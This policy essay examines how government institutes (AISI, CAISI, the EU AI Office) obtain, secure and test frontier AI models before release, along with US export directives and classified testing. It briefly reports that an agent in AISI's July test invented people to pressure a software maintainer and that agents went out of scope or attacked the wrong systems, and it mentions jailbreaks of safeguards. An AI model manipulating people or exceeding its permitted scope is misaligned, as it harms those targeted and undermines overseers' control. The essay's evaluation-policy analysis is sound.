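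Before it receives a model, AISI designs, reviews and approves its experiments, along with a draft of the report, so that staff can start as soon as they have access. The developer then provides the model, ideally including a helpful-only version. As a trusted partner, AISI can also have the filters disabled, as it did in its July cyber tests.

AISI divides its staff into groups, each with a list of named members who see only what their role requires. It gives each major developer and each pre-release test its own code name, so a misdirected email doesn't reveal that a particular company has a new model. Security specialists regularly try to break into its systems. AISI also recognised in 2024 that its own work might produce a more dangerous system than the one it received, which would need stronger protection. These measures protect secrets but do little to contain an agent, which helps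 explain how the July incident could happen at an institute that had thought carefully about security.

AISI tests models in three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If they reveal something worrying, AISI spends another one to two weeks on manual work, such as new ways of attacking the safeguards. A large jump in ability calls for several more weeks of testing with outside experts and sometimes human volunteers. If "several" means three, all three tiers together take about four and a half to seven weeks. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was barely enough time to finish the automated tests.

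AISI wants to talk to the developer's technical staff before and during testing, and to report back early enough for them to fix problems before release. But it also withholds some information. It wants developers to promise not to log its prompts, and in 2024 it was still working out how to disclose findings that might affect national security. Developers need to know about a weakness to fix it, but their engineers may not have clearance to hear the details.

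The public gets selected results, such as those for Mythos Preview's hacking ability. AISI said in 2024 that the science was too new for its tests to certify a model as safe. A developer that mentions AISI testing therefore isn't claiming government approval, though readers could easily think it is.

### CAISI and its changing mandate

CAISI started as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. That November, it and its British counterpart published a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

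In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mandate. CAISI became industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. It was to prioritize demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and comparisons with foreign models. CAISI later renegotiated its two agreements to fit the new mandate.

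CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the interagency TRAINS Taskforce provides feedback. The agreements also support testing in classified environments.

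Bringing in other agencies gives CAISI expertise that a small institute couldn't afford to hire. It also means a developer may have vetted CAISI's arrangements without knowing exactly who will use its model. CAISI has said little publicly about where it keeps models and transcripts, or for how long.

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Combined with another technique, the vulnerabilities could have let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

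| Stage | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Voluntary, full testing terms not public | Voluntary, five named developers, full terms not public |
| Access | Helpful-only versions, filters off | Often reduced or no safeguards |
| Secure handling | Outline public, retention periods not | Classified testing possible, storage and retention not public |
| Testing | Three tiers, some methods and tools public | Total number public, full list not |
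| Feedback | Discussions during testing, report before release | Some fixes made public by developers |
| Publication | Selected results | Stopped in 2026 |

The last row shows the biggest difference. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented a new executive order. In August, Congress started asking why the reports had stopped. The reports still hadn't resumed by November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

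CAISI hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after a presidential order to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

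### What the executive order says

The White House had trouble deciding how to review models. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that officials had to walk back a colleague's suggestion of an "FDA for AI", meaning safety reviews like those the agency conducts for medicines. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), Trump then postponed the signing ceremony for an executive order because he feared that a similar policy would slow American companies down. He signed the order less than two weeks later, on 2 June.

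The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed it and are therefore "covered frontier models".
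2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The terms have to deal with confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

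The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence. The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come much earlier than the public release, although news reports often describe them as the month before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that allowed two days would be within the limit. The full period contains about 21 working days, just over the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for an evaluation.

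The threshold covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers wouldn't meet it, so testing whether models can help make biological weapons still depends on CAISI's separate agreements. The order doesn't name CAISI.

Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, and quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who objects that a developer can't see or contest the benchmark. These complaints are fair for models already on the market, which the NSA can test without special permission. They are less convincing for unreleased models, because the NSA would need access to run the benchmark and the order gives it no power to demand access.

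Informal pressure may matter more. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the administration had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Less than two weeks earlier, a government order had led Anthropic to switch off its newest models, so OpenAI had good reason to take the request seriously.

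### A framework that only participants can read

Officials presented the finished framework to companies at the White House on 4 August. The companies there agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), while smaller AI labs objected to its secrecy. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those with access to the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September, and there has been no sign of a public version since.

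In September, Trump asked leading AI companies to carry out "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reports that his administration hasn't said how it will check whether they comply.

It makes sense to keep the benchmark itself secret, because developers could train models to do badly on published questions, and some questions might describe real weaknesses. These reasons don't apply to the rules for handling a model. If the framework requires an agency to delete its copy of the model after 30 days, or allows only named people to prompt it, publishing those rules would help an attacker very little. Other laboratories can copy the precautions in the American biosafety manual because it is public, but independent evaluators can't do the same with the framework because they aren't allowed to read it.

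The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's double role, because the agency's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the benchmarking, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. But several depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Each centre would also add another place from which a model could leak.

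### Classified testing

Some tests are almost impossible without secret information. For example, Anthropic's staff can't easily judge whether an answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous, because much of the relevant information is classified. Since 2024, the company has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile. Government specialists tested Claude in a classified environment to see whether it would reveal sensitive nuclear information.

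The NNSA then wrote a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff. Together they used the list to build a classifier that separated worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in early tests. This seems a good way to handle the problem, because the company got a working filter without receiving the secrets behind it, and the NNSA didn't need to read users' conversations.

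Tests of the Mythos model on classified government systems had a different purpose. An American official confirmed on 23 June 2026 that the model had found vulnerabilities in such systems, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. At a hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner had said that the model broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

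Warner was repeating what someone had told him. The official's statement supports the weaker claim that the model found a vulnerability, not that it broke in. It's also unclear what permissions the model started with, which could greatly affect how impressive the result was.

A test like this produces extremely sensitive records, whatever its exact results. Its transcripts would describe ways into secret US networks, whereas the transcript of an ordinary cyber test may contain an exploit for one company's software. The developer may also never receive the transcripts, in which case it can't check whether its model behaved well.

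Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet. This helps contain an agent, although one that strayed could still damage something important inside the network. Because of this isolation, the model probably had to run on the government's secure systems or in a cloud service approved for classified information. If so, a copy of the weights left Anthropic's usual servers. Neither Anthropic nor the government has said publicly how this worked.

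### The ban on foreign nationals

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received an export control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to block access to the models for every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

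Anthropic complied but objected. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard for recalls to every company, nearly all new releases would stop. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

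More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives also asked the government to lift the directive. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". But when the dispute ended, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as more effective at this than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It based its case instead on the safeguards around Fable 5 and on how little the jailbreak had unlocked.

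According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government's concern came from a report by Amazon researchers. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

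Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and the government hasn't published its account. But others who have the Amazon report could repeat the comparison fairly easily, and the government eventually lifted the controls.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. On 26 June, the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department confirmed the decision.

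Government testing before release did not prevent these events. The US government, AISI and others had spent weeks, and thousands of hours in total, attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic has since promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff and computing power for testing, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. It could be reluctant to give that notice if a minor finding might lead to another shutdown. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a clear scale for judging jailbreaks, which would reduce the risk that a company is penalized for reporting one.

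### What nationality rules would do to evaluations

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's briefing, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. It advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

For evaluators, this would be more than an administrative chore. Suppose that a quarter of the people qualified to test a model are foreign nationals. If an evaluator picks ten of them without regard to nationality, the chance that the whole team could legally do the work is only

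$$0.75^{10} \approx 0.06.$$

An evaluator could plan its hiring around the rule, but not once a one-week test has begun. Even a team of only Americans might need a foreign engineer at the developer to explain how the model works.

The rule is also a crude way to prevent misuse. It excludes a British government scientist with a security clearance but admits an unvetted American. The rules on dangerous pathogens also consider nationality, but they bar only citizens of countries that the US lists as sponsors of terrorism, and they exempt permanent residents. Anthropic's description of the June directive mentions no such exceptions. A ban might still slow down a foreign state trying to recruit insiders, but background checks on everyone would address that more directly.

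AISI has the most to lose from restrictions on foreign access because it is a foreign government's institute. It had just helped to test Fable 5's safeguards when the directive arrived. By Anthropic's description, AISI's British staff could not have used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 while the directive was in force. If the directive had lasted another month, the July incident could not have involved Mythos 5, but AISI also would not have discovered that the model would invent people to pressure a software maintainer.

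The US would also lose out under a nationality rule, because AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget. Two institutes that test the same model can catch each other's mistakes or divide the work. They could keep doing this under the rule if American staff ran AISI's tests and sent back the scores, but AISI would have to reveal its questions to another government and ask someone else to follow up any strange answers. A permanent exemption for named people at allied institutes would work better.

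It isn't known whether the American framework contains one. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it's unclear whether any foreign government can qualify as a trusted partner.

### The EU AI Office can demand access

The European Union has instead given its AI Office legal powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't show whether the developer is complying with the law. It can also evaluate one to investigate serious risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from an official panel of independent scientists.

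In outline, the EU AI Office consults a board of member states and may first talk to the developer about the developer's own tests. It then sends a request that states the legal basis, the reasons and the deadline. It can ask for access through an API or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

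These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, and there is no publicly known case of the AI Office using them to obtain a model. The Act exempts research and testing, so the office probably can't demand access to most models before release. It doesn't need a developer's permission, as AISI and CAISI do for their early access, but it may not get access until a model already has millions of users. The EU's code of practice partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to arrange outside evaluations before release.

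A model that its developer never sells in Europe is even harder to access. In May, European governments were asking for access to models like Mythos so they could run their own security tests.

European and American rules could also conflict. The AI Office's staff are foreign nationals under American law. If the US issued another directive like June's while the office was requesting access, the developer could break US law by granting access and EU law by refusing. Withdrawing the model from Europe might be the only quick way to resolve the conflict.

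### Government secrets and government interests

Unlike any private evaluator, a government can tell testers which weapons a hostile group is trying to build, and can have people with security clearances check a model's answers to nuclear questions against classified facts. Governments also have buildings designed to keep spies out. A government institute is therefore the right evaluator for tests that depend on such secrets, but it has no obvious advantage over a competent independent organisation for routine tests of published software flaws.

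Security clearances and secure buildings don't guarantee safety, either. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that almost certainly came from the NSA. Criminals and states then used them, most famously in the WannaCry attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Stolen model weights would be harder to defend against, because no patch can remove the model's abilities from a stolen copy.

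A government that collects models without safeguards from several developers becomes a more attractive target for attackers than any one of those developers. It can avoid much of this risk by testing models on the developers' servers and deleting any copies it has to hold elsewhere once testing ends.

The NSA protects American networks, but unlike METR or Apollo Research, it also breaks into foreign ones. A model that arrives for testing without its filters could be very useful for breaking in. The AI Now Institute's article raises the concern that governments may use harmful capabilities that companies are building or testing. The executive order calls for "use" requirements, which might forbid this, but nobody outside the process can read them. The agency has the same conflict of interest over flaws that a model finds during a test, because it might prefer to keep quiet about a flaw it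 could exploit itself.

According to the Associated Press, Anthropic has raised concerns about how the US armed forces would use its AI. A developer with such concerns may hesitate to hand over a helpful-only model unless the agreement clearly separates evaluation from military operations.

Outsiders also find it harder to check a government than a company. The public knows a good deal about the summer's incidents because OpenAI and Anthropic published reports and let METR examine their records. AISI also published a report, so a government institute can be open about its mistakes when the test isn't classified. If an agent had attacked the wrong system during a classified test, the public might never have heard about it, and other evaluators would have had no chance to fix the same fault in their own tests.

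Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Both could happen, but softened or suppressed findings would be harder to detect while CAISI publishes nothing.

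Even a classified programme could publish how many models it holds, how long it keeps them, whether operational staff may use them, and how many times an agent has gone out of scope, without revealing any test questions. An inspector with a security clearance who reports to someone other than the NSA could check the figures.
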